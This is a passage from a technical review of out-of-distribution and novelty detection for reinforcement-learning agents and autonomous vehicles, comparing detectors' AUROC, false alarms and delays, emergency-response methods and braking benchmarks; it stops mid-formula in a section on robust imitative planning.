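Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a random novel moment a higher score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A detector in use needs a threshold, so its false-alarm rate and detection delay also matter. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps on which the detector raises an alarm. The detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the novelty to the next alarm.

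If a car's camera supplies 30 images a second and the false-alarm rate is 1% per image, ordinary driving would produce a false alarm about every three seconds, or more than a thousand an hour. A car that braked hard at each one would be a hazard. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a rate of about one in 108,000 images. Consecutive images look alike, so false alarms would probably come in bursts and cause fewer separate interruptions than these figures suggest, but 1% would still be far too high.

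A high AUROC doesn't rule out false alarms. A detector might score 1% of normal images, perhaps those with a low sun, above every novel image and rank everything else correctly. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a novel image would also raise a false alarm on that 1%.

An early benchmark shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise frequent false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested prediction-error detectors on seven simulated control problems in which RL agents observe between 4 and 28 numbers at each step. Danesh and Fern altered either the sensor readings or the physics partway through an episode, and avoided changes that made the agent crash at once, since those are trivial to detect. For the sensor faults, the average AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across the problems, and alarms came about five or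 six steps after the fault. But the detectors also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, which at 30 steps a second would mean roughly three to five false alarms every second. Danesh and Fern considered such rates too high for practical use and called for an improvement of orders of magnitude.

These detectors already used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, a standard way to suppress false alarms. It keeps a running total of how far recent scores exceed their normal average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The total builds up when scores stay high, but the effect of an isolated high score soon fades. Alarms come later with this method because the total needs time to grow.

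### Detection from camera images

Some of the first detection results for agents that work from images came from altered versions of Pong. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro measured how much their models' estimates of each action's value varied, rather than having the models predict the next image. They used either an ensemble or MC DropConnect, which needs less computation because it runs one network repeatedly with random connections switched off.

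Larger changes to the images sometimes made them harder for the ensemble to detect. Its best AUROC was 0.910, on images with motion blur, but the score fell to 0.861 and then 0.841 at the next two levels of blur. Pixelation lowered the score more, from 0.823 to 0.634 as the images became coarser. With Gaussian noise, the score instead rose from 0.647 at a moderate level to 0.831 at the heaviest. This may be because noise adds strange detail that makes the models' outputs differ, while blur and pixelation remove detail that could make them differ.

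Those figures are the best of several trials, and the average can be much lower. On the benchmark's cart-pole problem, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its mean over five trials was 0.883. The Pong results also don't measure how soon an alarm would come or how often false alarms would interrupt a normal game.

Zollicoffer and colleagues ran a broader test four years later using DreamerV2, an RL agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy inside that model. DreamerV2 keeps a summary h of the episode so far and turns each new image x into a compact code z. It estimates z first from h alone, then from h and x together. The gap between the two estimates, called surprise, is a prediction error measured on codes instead of pixels.

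Their detector raises an alarm when the following inequality fails:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and h₀ is a blank history. The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full estimate when given only the image than when given neither the image nor the history. In a familiar situation, the history predicts the image well and the image is informative by itself, so the left side is small and the right side is large. Novelty can raise the left side, lower the right side, or both.

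This rule is attractive because nobody has to set a threshold, which would require some idea of how large the novelty will be. However, Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can fail without any novelty, because KL divergence lacks some properties of an ordinary distance.

They trained agents in normal environments, then ran them for 300 episodes in each altered one without further learning. The environments were a MiniGrid level with a key and a locked door, four Atari games, and four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots and other mechanisms that the agents controlled from images. For comparison, they tested RIQN, the strongest method from Danesh and Fern, which uses an ensemble of networks to predict a range of possible next readings. They also tested PP-Mare, their own simpler detector, which compares the image the world model predicted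 with the one it rebuilds after receiving the real image. The table shows AUROCs for six of the 41 changes they reported.

| Change | World-model bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.938 |
| MiniGrid: agent jumps to a random place | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| MiniGrid: lava appears around the goal | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
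| Boxing (Atari): one of the agent's arms stops working | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Cart-pole: mild noise in the image | 0.853 | 0.600 | at least 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot: heavily damped joints | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 |

The bound scored at least 0.99 on seven of the 12 Atari changes, but it performed poorly on changes visible only in how a body moves. On the four-legged robot with heavily damped joints, it scored at chance, with an average delay of 113 steps. The lava result is more worrying for safety, because that change was the most dangerous in MiniGrid and the one on which the bound scored lowest.

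The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks. If that is a rate per image, 1% would still allow a false alarm about every three seconds at 30 images a second, though the true rate may be well below 1%. The bound also ran about 500 times faster than RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times faster on the control tasks.

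RIQN's results show why a short delay means little without the false-positive rate. On the cart-pole task with heavy damping, its average delay was 1.66 steps, compared with 25 for the bound. But its AUROC there was 0.520, and its false-positive rate on the normal cart-pole task was as high as 68%. A program that raised alarms at random on 68% of steps would raise its first after about 1.5 steps on average.

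An efficient policy visits few places, so a detector fitted to its experience may treat the rest of a familiar world as new. A further experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed this weakness. They disabled the goal in the MiniGrid level, so that reaching it no longer ended the task, and counted an alarm as correct if it came when the agent interacted with the fake goal. The bound was right only 49% of the time. It often raised an alarm earlier, when the agent looked through the open door. The trained policy had always crossed the room in the same direction, so the world model had little training on some ordinary views. When the experimenters trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%.

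### Noise that persists from step to step

Many tests create novelty by adding independent noise, meaning that the error at one step has no connection with the error at the next. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* objects that real faults seldom behave this way. A smudge on a camera lens spoils every image in much the same way until someone cleans it. The paper's own tests therefore use noise with a memory:

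Y_t = φ · Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here Y_t is the error at step t, ε_t is a fresh random part, and φ sets how much of the previous error remains. With φ = 0.95, an error that makes a reading too high will probably keep readings too high for many steps. In a second version, each error depends on the error two steps earlier.

The experimenters trained agents with noise that was independent at each time step. At a random moment in each test episode, they switched to noise that was correlated over time but equally strong, so a detector couldn't succeed just by reacting to the arrival of noise. In the simplest test, the observation was only noise. PEDM, then a leading detector, scored 0.51 and 0.50 on the two versions and never raised an alarm within the 200 steps. PEDM uses an ensemble to sample many predictions of the next state and uses the smallest prediction error as its score. Its failure makes sense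 because the best prediction of independent noise is its average, and the error of that prediction stays about the same when the noise becomes correlated but keeps its strength.

DEXTER, the paper's own detector, analyzes the last ten steps together. It calculates hundreds of statistics for each reading and scores how easily random cuts through the data separate them from normal examples. It reached 0.89 and 0.83 on the same tests and raised alarms after about 20 and 28 steps. When the experimenters added the noise to the readings of three control problems, DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 settings. PEDM remained better at detecting severe, sudden faults. When the effect of a cart-pole agent's actions was strongly altered, PEDM scored 0.94 and raised an alarm after 1.7 steps, compared with 0.64 and 50 steps for DEXTER. The paper suggests combining the two.

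The objection is sound, though earlier tests had given the problem some attention. Danesh and Fern included a sensor error that grew during the episode. They found that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect it, while one-step predictions usually worked better for sudden sensor faults.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reused the new tests but replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the last ten readings, and the similarity between the latest reading and the others. This detector matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 settings with noise in the readings and in 10 of 12 with noise in the state itself. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

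Neither statistic measures how one step depends on the last, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why they work. The reason is probably averaging. Ten independent errors of typical size 1 mostly cancel, so their average is typically about 0.3, but if each error carries over most of the previous one, they hardly cancel and the average stays close to 1. If that is the reason, a basic statistic is enough once the detector considers more than one step. Both sets of experiments gave the agents numbers rather than camera images, so it remains unclear how well either detector would handle a real smudge on a lens.

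### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a wider mix of faults, several of which develop over time. The test environment is LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently. The RL agent receives eight numbers and no images: the craft's position and velocity in two directions, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. At each step, the agent fires one of three engines or none.

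Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors on 30 normal episodes and tested them on 20 faulty episodes for each of nine faults. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and in the faulty ones the fault begins at step 166. They applied the first five faults in the table below to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never had to respond to them. The other four acted during the flight and could push the craft into states it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

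| Fault | What changes after step 166 | Detector with the best AUROC | AUROC | Its mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Independent noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Values of some readings change places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
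| Regime switch | Readings jump to a new level and vary more | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine control | The craft often repeats an earlier action | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state becomes larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Changes become larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
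| Gradual drift | Changes grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

An episode has 334 steps left when the fault begins, so a detection delay of 334 means that the detector never raised an alarm. Independent noise, the subject of the objection above, was almost perfectly detectable. Delayed readings were much harder to detect because each one is a normal reading that arrives late.

The score of 0.636 for action-dependent dynamics may partly reflect how the benchmark labels its data. It labels every step after 166 as faulty, including steps when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and at chance on the rest would score about 0.63.

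PEDM had the best mean AUROC across the nine faults, at 0.874, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm:

| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps | False positives when catching 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest miss among sampled predictions | 0.874 | 271.9 | 37.8% |
| Time-series features | Averages, slopes and similar statistics over a recent window | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38.4% |
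| Density | How rare the state is among normal ones | 0.730 | 163.1 | 60.9% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several models' predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64.2% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130.3 | 66.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average, allowing for the usual spread | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74.3% |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast the flight departs from a similar normal one | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74.2% |
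| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 145.5 | 80.6% |

The last two columns use different thresholds. To measure delays, Mittag and colleagues set each threshold from normal data, as an engineer would have to. To measure false positives, they lowered each threshold until the detector caught 95% of faulty steps, which requires already having the faulty data. At that threshold, even PEDM raised alarms on more than a third of normal steps.

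The AUROCs in both tables come from a matched-time comparison, which avoids an error that is easy to make with agents. A lander starts high and moving and ends near the ground, so late steps differ from early ones even when nothing is wrong. If scores from before the fault are compared with scores from after it, a detector can do well just by separating early steps from late ones. Mittag and colleagues therefore paired every faulty flight with a normal flight from the same random seed and compared the two at the same step numbers. For example, they compared the score at step 300 of a faulty flight only with normal scores from the same late part of the flight.

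They also carried out a null run, in which they labelled everything after step 166 of normal flights as faulty and calculated the AUROC. Since there was no fault to find, a sound detector should score about 0.5, but the Lyapunov detector scored 0.812. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 in the ordinary before-and-after comparison to 0.539 with matched times, because it had mainly learned to distinguish early steps from late ones. Five other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68 in the null run, so the problem wasn't confined to the Lyapunov detector. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874 after matching.

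Matching doesn't remove every ambiguity. A fault that acts during the flight soon takes the craft somewhere the normal one never went, and a detector can react to the unusual position rather than the fault itself. This is probably how the density detector caught the stuck engine control, after an average of 45 steps. That delay may be acceptable for a lander with time to recover, but a car could leave its lane before the detector raises an alarm.

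Detection also depends heavily on the severity of the fault. PEDM reached its AUROC of 0.927 on scaled dynamics when every change of state was 2.2 times its normal size. When the changes were only 15% larger than normal, its AUROC was 0.608. All these figures come from one game and one trained policy, and Mittag and colleagues present them more as a demonstration of the benchmark than as a ranking of methods.

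PEDM's long delays are mostly due to its threshold, which is the highest score on normal data not used for fitting. A single odd step in a normal flight can push that threshold above most of the scores from a real fault. On scaled dynamics, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 against 0.927), but it raised an alarm after 27 steps, while PEDM took 297. The time-series detector would be the better choice for triggering an emergency response, provided its false alarms were rare enough.

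## How is an emergency response tested?

After an alarm, something has to choose how the car brakes and steers, and a test has to measure whether those choices help prevent a collision. In the vending machine experiment, Maguire and colleagues test a method that has no prepared response. After the alarm, the method chooses a response using the images that arrive while the car is still approaching the obstacle.

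### From image error to alarm

The method uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. Maguire and colleagues trained it on 72,000 images from one simulated hour of obstacle-free driving. During the test, the method averages the squared reconstruction error over each new image.

The car would lose distance it needs if the alarm went off only once this error reached a threshold, so the method predicts future errors. It fits a parabola to the last 15 errors, which cover three quarters of a second, and extends the curve by seven steps. It raises an alarm if the last three predicted errors exceed the threshold.

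As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose five consecutive errors are 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.014. Extending this line for eight more steps gives values from 0.015 to 0.022. If the threshold is 0.0195, the last three values exceed it and the alarm sounds, even though the latest measured error is still well below it. If the errors had risen half as fast, from 0.012 to 0.014, the eighth value would be 0.018 and the alarm would not sound.

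Requiring three high values gives less protection against false alarms than it seems to, because all three lie on one fitted curve. If the curve is rising, they all exceed the threshold as soon as the earliest does, so the rule amounts to extrapolating five steps instead of seven. A patch of glare that raises the error for half a second could still trigger a false alarm.

Maguire and colleagues looked at the errors from driving without obstacles, then set a separate threshold for each of the five places where they put obstacles. The thresholds range from 29 to 38. A threshold of 35 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. Using 38 everywhere would delay alarms in some streets, and using 29 everywhere would probably cause more false alarms in others. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the method would interrupt ordinary driving.

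### Searching for a response on the move

After an alarm, the method takes over from the driver for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. At each step it chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first ranges from full braking at 0 through coasting at 0.5 to full throttle at 1. The second sets the steering, from full left to full right.

The aim is to find actions that slow the rise of the reconstruction error. If ẽ_t is the error at step t after smoothing, the method tries to minimise

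ė_t = ẽ_t − ẽ_{t−1}

The error's rate of change is a better target than the error itself because an obstacle keeps growing in the image until the car stops, even if it brakes hard. Braking makes the error rise more slowly and then level off. Swerving may make it fall, so the rate becomes negative.

The method starts with no information about how each action affects this rate. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search technique for problems in which every trial is expensive. Each action and its result form one data point, so the whole response can use about 30 of them. A statistical model called a Gaussian process turns the data points so far into two values for every possible action a: an estimate μ(a) of how well it would work, and a variance σ²(a), which is small near actions the car has tried and large elsewhere. The next action is the one with the highest value of

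μ(a) + √(β · σ²(a))

Suppose the car first brakes lightly while turning left, and the error rises slowly. It then accelerates while turning right, and the error rises fast. The estimate μ is now favourable near the first action and unfavourable near the second. Hard braking with the wheels straight is unlike either, so its variance is large, and the second term of the formula gives it a bonus, scaled by β. Because β starts at 0.07 and reaches zero after five steps, the car experiments for only a quarter of a second, or about 1.4 metres at 20 km/h. It then takes the action with the best estimate. The method also discounts older results, because the same turn of the wheel can have a different effect when the obstacle is closer.

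The 1.5 seconds are simulated time. As Maguire and colleagues describe the loop, the simulator moves on after the agent has chosen an action, so slow computation would not make the car travel any farther before it responds. On a real road, the car would keep moving while the agent computed.

### Results in the nine scenarios

The scenarios place nine stationary obstacles at five locations, A to E. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car avoided a collision. For comparison, a second version of the car chose its actions at random after the alarm. A car that took no action hit the obstacle every time.

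| Obstacle and location | Search, 20 km/h | Random, 20 km/h | Search, 30 km/h | Random, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car, A | 80 | 10 | 82 | 5 |
| Rubbish container, B | 65 | 20 | 90 | 25 |
| Motorcycle, B | 75 | 35 | 75 | 10 |
| Red car, C | 75 | 50 | 80 | 25 |
| Vending machine, C | 75 | 25 | 85 | 70 |
| Blue car, D | 45 | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| Cash machine, D | 75 | 30 | 70 | 25 |
| Orange car, E | 70 | 25 | 25 | 7.5 |
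| Street sign, E | 80 | 15 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
| Average | 71 | 24 | 68.8 | 25 |

At 20 km/h, the experimenters tested the whole system, including the alarm, with 20 runs per scenario. At 30 km/h, they triggered the response by hand, at the same point for both versions, and ran each scenario between 20 and 100 times. This difference is probably why the car avoided the rubbish container more often at the higher speed.

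Some failures began with a late alarm. On average the alarm came when the car was about 8 metres from the obstacle, which at 20 km/h leaves 1.4 seconds, slightly less than the full response takes. Other failures happened at locations D and E, which are on curves. Swerving towards the inside of a bend needs much sharper steering than swerving towards the outside, and the search sometimes chose the inside. Wide obstacles made this worse. At 30 km/h the car avoided the street sign in 57.5% of runs but the orange car, at the same place, in only 25%.

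Random action is a weak baseline, since about half of all random choices press the throttle. The paper doesn't include the obvious alternative, which is to brake as hard as possible when the alarm sounds. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road, that is about 2.2 metres from 20 km/h and 5 metres from 30 km/h. With 8 metres available on average, a car that simply braked might well have beaten the search's 71%.

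Maguire and colleagues say their aim was to show that reducing the error can guide a useful response without any knowledge of what the obstacle is, not to build the best obstacle avoidance for cars. The comparison with random action supports this, though only for nine scenarios. It doesn't show whether the search is worth its complexity when the car can brake.

### Is a more familiar view a safer one?

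The method depends on the assumption that actions which make the images more familiar also make the car safer. The main argument for this is that a policy works well in situations like those it trained in, so returning to such a situation should make it reliable again. Maguire and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that descends until airflow near the ground makes it hard to control. Climbing returns it to familiar conditions and restores control. They also cite earlier findings that neural networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. In their green-car scenario, the error rose more slowly and levelled off lower with the search than with random action or no action.

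That last observation comes from a scene in which the only unfamiliar object was a stationary obstacle, which was also the only danger. Keeping such an obstacle small in the camera image, or out of it, lowers the error. In some runs the error fell because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. This is a good move in an empty street, but the forward image would look just as familiar if a lorry were coming up fast from behind in that lane.

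A dangerous situation can also look familiar. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair has a standard scenario, and the other changes a single thing at the same place. In one set of pairs, the change is a wall blocking the road, and most of the walls have a full-size photograph of a road on them. The four strongest learned drivers, all trained by imitation, scored close to 100 on the ordinary routes and zero on the ones with the wall. One of them, which used a single front camera, planned its path along the road in the photograph. The picture can't explain every failure, since another of the four received object positions instead of images. Nobody ran the emergency-response method on these routes, but an autoencoder trained on roads should reconstruct a good photograph of a road well, so its error would stay low until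 the crash.

A less contrived case is a car ahead that brakes hard. Each image shows an ordinary car on an ordinary road. The danger comes from how fast the gap between the two cars closes, which a score for single images doesn't measure directly.

*Fail2Drive* also includes the opposite case, a strange but harmless view. When Gerstenecker and colleagues put a mailbox on the centre line, where it blocked nobody, one driving model swerved widely round it and risked hitting other traffic, apparently because traffic cones in its training data stood in similar positions. A method that minimises image error could make the same mistake, because an unfamiliar mailbox raises the error whether or not it is in the way.

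One way to identify harmless novelties is to check whether they affect the car's next action. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at a given location and check whether the planner (the program that chooses the car's action) would then act differently. They use the result to decide which parts of a camera image deserve a closer look. A benchmark designer could run the same test with a trusted planner and label a novelty as harmless if it doesn't change what the car should do.

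Another way is to predict collisions without measuring novelty. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to estimate from the internal outputs of a camera-based driving system whether its planned path would hit something. When the estimated risk was high, the car braked to a standstill. In closed-loop tests with stationary, crossing and oncoming vehicles, this cut the collision rate of one system, UniAD, from 63.9% to 23.7%. However, the network learns from examples of plans that did collide, so its estimates could be poor for hazards unlike those in the examples.

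### Responses prepared in advance

A fixed fallback avoids the search. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* tested one on a simulated 16-metre lorry that an RL agent drove along a motorway. The agent received only the positions and speeds of vehicles within 200 metres. Ten neural networks each estimated the value of ten possible actions, and the experimenters measured each action's uncertainty as the spread of its estimates divided by their average. In ordinary traffic this ratio settled at about 0.01, so they ruled out any action for which it exceeded 0.02. If this ruled out all ten, the lorry stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

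In one test, a vehicle stood still in the lorry's lane while slower traffic blocked the lane beside it. The networks gave the highest value to driving on at 25 metres per second, but their uncertainty exceeded the limit as soon as the stopped vehicle came within range, and the lorry braked in time. At its braking rate, the lorry needed about 78 metres to stop, and it had more than twice that distance. A standard RL agent without the uncertainty rule also braked, but too late.

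In another test, the lorry was behind a slow vehicle and a car was approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The standard agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The uncertain agent ruled out the lane change but not gentle braking in its own lane, so it slowed slightly, let the car pass and then overtook, without needing the fallback. Measuring uncertainty separately for each action helped because a single measure for the whole situation would have triggered hard braking. These are individual demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rate over many events.

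Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, ran a broader test of the same idea. The agent again received numbers, here the distances, speeds and accelerations of up to four other vehicles at a crossing. Its fallback was to give way, braking up to twice as hard as normally allowed. The uncertainty rule removed every collision from the 100 test episodes that resembled training. In one of these episodes, the agent without the rule braked too late and crashed, but its uncertainty had risen sharply beforehand, so the rule also prevented a crash in a rare situation within the training distribution.

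Hoel and colleagues then raised the other vehicles' desired speeds from between 8 and 12 metres per second in training to as much as 20 in the test. The rule prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the agent used its fallback more often as the speeds increased. The results don't separate the times when giving way was necessary from the times when the agent could have crossed safely, and an agent that gave way at every crossing would also have few collisions.

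Some emergencies call for a different plan, not a stop. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained two RL agents to turn left across oncoming traffic. The input was eight numbers: the car's own position and speed, and the position and time to collision of the three nearest vehicles. The first agent found the fastest solution, which was to accelerate and cross in front of the first oncoming car. The second agent had the same task but paid a penalty for driving like the first:

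penalty = −1 / (M + 0.1)

M measures how much the two agents' speeds differ over an episode. If the second agent copied the first exactly, M would be 0 and the penalty would be −10, twice the −5 penalty for a collision. If M were 1, the penalty would be about −0.9. The second agent learned to slow down and cross between two oncoming cars.

Lecerf and colleagues then imitated a less reliable sensor by enlarging the collision zone around the first oncoming car by 50%. The fast turn now ended in a crash, while the slow one remained safe. The experiment shows that a usable second plan existed, but not that the car would have switched to it in time, because the researchers left the automatic switch for later work. Timing could matter a great deal, since a car that has already accelerated towards the first gap may be unable to slow down for the next one.

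### What braking costs

The search and the fallbacks above are both scored on avoiding collisions, and a benchmark that scores only this will favour heavy braking. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) measured one side effect of heavy braking. They added an emergency brake to a camera-based driving model trained by imitation and ran it twice in each of 150 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that recreates recorded drives.

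The brake follows a fixed rule. If d is the gap to the obstacle in metres and c is the speed at which the gap is closing, the rule first subtracts a safety margin and then calculates the deceleration the car needs:

g = d − 2.5 − 0.4c

required deceleration = c² / 2g

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, g is 13.5 metres and the car needs to decelerate at 3.7 m/s². This is above the limit of 3 m/s², so the brake engages. With a gap of 25 metres, the required deceleration is 2.7 m/s², so the brake does not engage, but the car is not allowed to speed up.

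| Scenes out of 150 | Driver alone, two runs | With emergency brake, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Collision that was the car's fault | 35 and 33 | 12 and 10 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 15 and 15 | 25 and 23 |
| Car left the road | 22 and 23 | 27 and 31 |

The simulator doesn't count a collision as the car's fault when another vehicle hits it from behind, so these collisions barely affect the official score. If they counted as much as other collisions, the additional rear-end collisions would cancel between a third and a half of the improvement. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and also that they tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes. The brake is also limited in unfamiliar situations because it responds only to people and six kinds of vehicle. It would probably not have braked for the vending machine.

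Needless braking should be counted separately, in scenes where nothing is wrong, because an agent can evidently brake too often and still hit people. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) filled CARLA streets with pedestrians whose movements came from recordings of real people. Some cross the road, some start to cross and stop, and some only stand and gesture. Three driving agents that had almost no collisions on a standard CARLA test had up to 7.43 per kilometre here, and they braked unnecessarily in up to 33% of cases.

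The mix of scenes can hide this problem. For example, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) counts a missed brake as an error only if braking could have prevented the collision. In tests where a car ahead braked, its system failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But those tests included only 18 cases in which no braking was needed, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the system braked in 4 of them. Tests with crossing traffic included 71,497 such cases, and the system braked needlessly in 1.12% of them. It also failed to brake in 24% of the avoidable collisions.

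Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect from the share of samples that involved a collision. With their monitor set to catch half of all collisions, 95% of its alarms for UniAD were correct in the simulated emergencies, where about half of the samples involved a collision. On recordings of ordinary driving, where collisions were rare, between 46.5% and 63.1% of alarms were correct across the four systems they tested.

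### Late braking and moving obstacles

A detector can score almost perfectly on scenes where the car still brakes too late. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that receives images from four cameras, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal representation whether the obstacle was present, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, some of the planned paths ran into it. At 8 metres, most of the plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

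Cercola and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test with a moving obstacle. In 38 AlpaSim scenes, a car drove ahead of the model's car, and in a second version of each scene it stopped. The model had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 of them. It slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the version in which the other car drove on, but still hit the stopped car in 13. When they supplied the stopped car's exact position and forced the planned path to end before it, there were no collisions, so the model was able to plan a stop. However, the constraint was always active, so the test did not measure whether the car could detect when to use it.

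The score should also account for how long a program takes to choose an action. This model took about 2.3 seconds to produce each new plan, and a car at 30 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. If the simulator paused until each plan was ready, the delay would not affect the result.

When a collision is unavoidable, its severity still depends on the response. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs almost 14 metres to stop, so if it starts braking 10 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h. A simple success rate counts this the same as a collision at full speed. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) instead records the car's speed when the brake engages and at the collision, and for false alarms the lowest speed the car reaches. However, the other vehicles in its simulator replay recorded movements and don't react, so a car behind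 can't slow down when the test car does. Ramesh and colleagues use a medical scale to convert each collision into a probability of serious injury, which was 12.94% for the worst of their three agents.

### A driver that always brakes

The simplest check on all these scores is to include a driver that brakes in every scene, whatever the camera shows. Cercola and colleagues created something close to this to show how counting only planned collisions can mislead. They gave another driving model the same frame over and over, so that nothing appeared to move. The model scored perfectly on that measure because its plans were too short to reach an obstacle.

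Testing a driving model in harmless scenes shows whether it also brakes when there is no hazard. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs its dangerous scenes with harmless ones and reports how often a model brakes in the harmless ones. In its tests on recorded images, additional training raised one model's share of collision-free plans from 56% to 74%, but also led it to brake needlessly in 13% of the harmless scenes. A second model braked in every harmless scene before and after the training, so its braking in dangerous scenes is little evidence that it responds to hazards.

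A more informative second baseline for the method of Maguire and colleagues would be a car with the same alarm that brakes fully as soon as the alarm sounds. Any difference in collisions would then come from the search, not the detector. The search might show no advantage in the nine scenarios, since a car at 20 or 30 km/h can usually stop within 8 metres. It could help more where braking alone fails, as with the obstacle 10 metres ahead at 50 km/h, if the next lane is free. Repeating that scene with a lorry in the next lane would test whether the car swerves only when it is safe to.

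## Can an agent carry on safely instead of stopping?

CARNOVEL, an early benchmark from 2020, tests whether an agent can finish a journey on roads unlike those it trained on. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* introduced the benchmark and a planning method meant to cope with such roads.

All the agents in that comparison learned by imitating recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a single town, and the most successful ones received laser scans instead of camera images. All the agents then drove on kinds of road missing from the recordings: hills, roundabouts and turns that aren't right angles. Other tasks take place in a busy town. Each task has a fixed start and destination, and every agent attempted it ten times from randomised conditions, which gives 40 runs on hills, 50 on roundabouts and 70 on turns. A run succeeds only if the car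 arrives without an accident or a breach of the traffic rules.

CARNOVEL also defines three scores of its own:

- The detection score is the correlation between an agent's uncertainty and its infractions, judged over windows of four seconds.
- The recovery score is the percentage of manoeuvres an agent completes in novel scenes where agents that ignore their own uncertainty fail.
- The adaptation score is the rise in success rate as an expert supplies more demonstrations during the test.

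The recovery score comes closest to measuring whether an agent can carry on, but it depends on which other agents are in the comparison. The camera-based agent failed all 70 runs on unfamiliar turns. If it were the only baseline, the best planner's recovery score would be 87%, the same as its success rate. A stronger baseline failed in 18 of the 70 runs, and the best planner failed in 9. If the runs are matched one to one, the best planner recovered in between half and all of those 18. The same planner would get a different score against other baselines, so plain success rates are easier to compare.

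### Planning for the most pessimistic model

The paper's method, robust imitative planning, trains several neural networks on the same demonstrations. A plan y is a sequence of future positions for the car. Given the current scene x, network k assigns the plan a likelihood q_k(y | x), which is high if the expert would probably have driven that way. The planner then chooses

y* = arg max_y min_k [log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y)]

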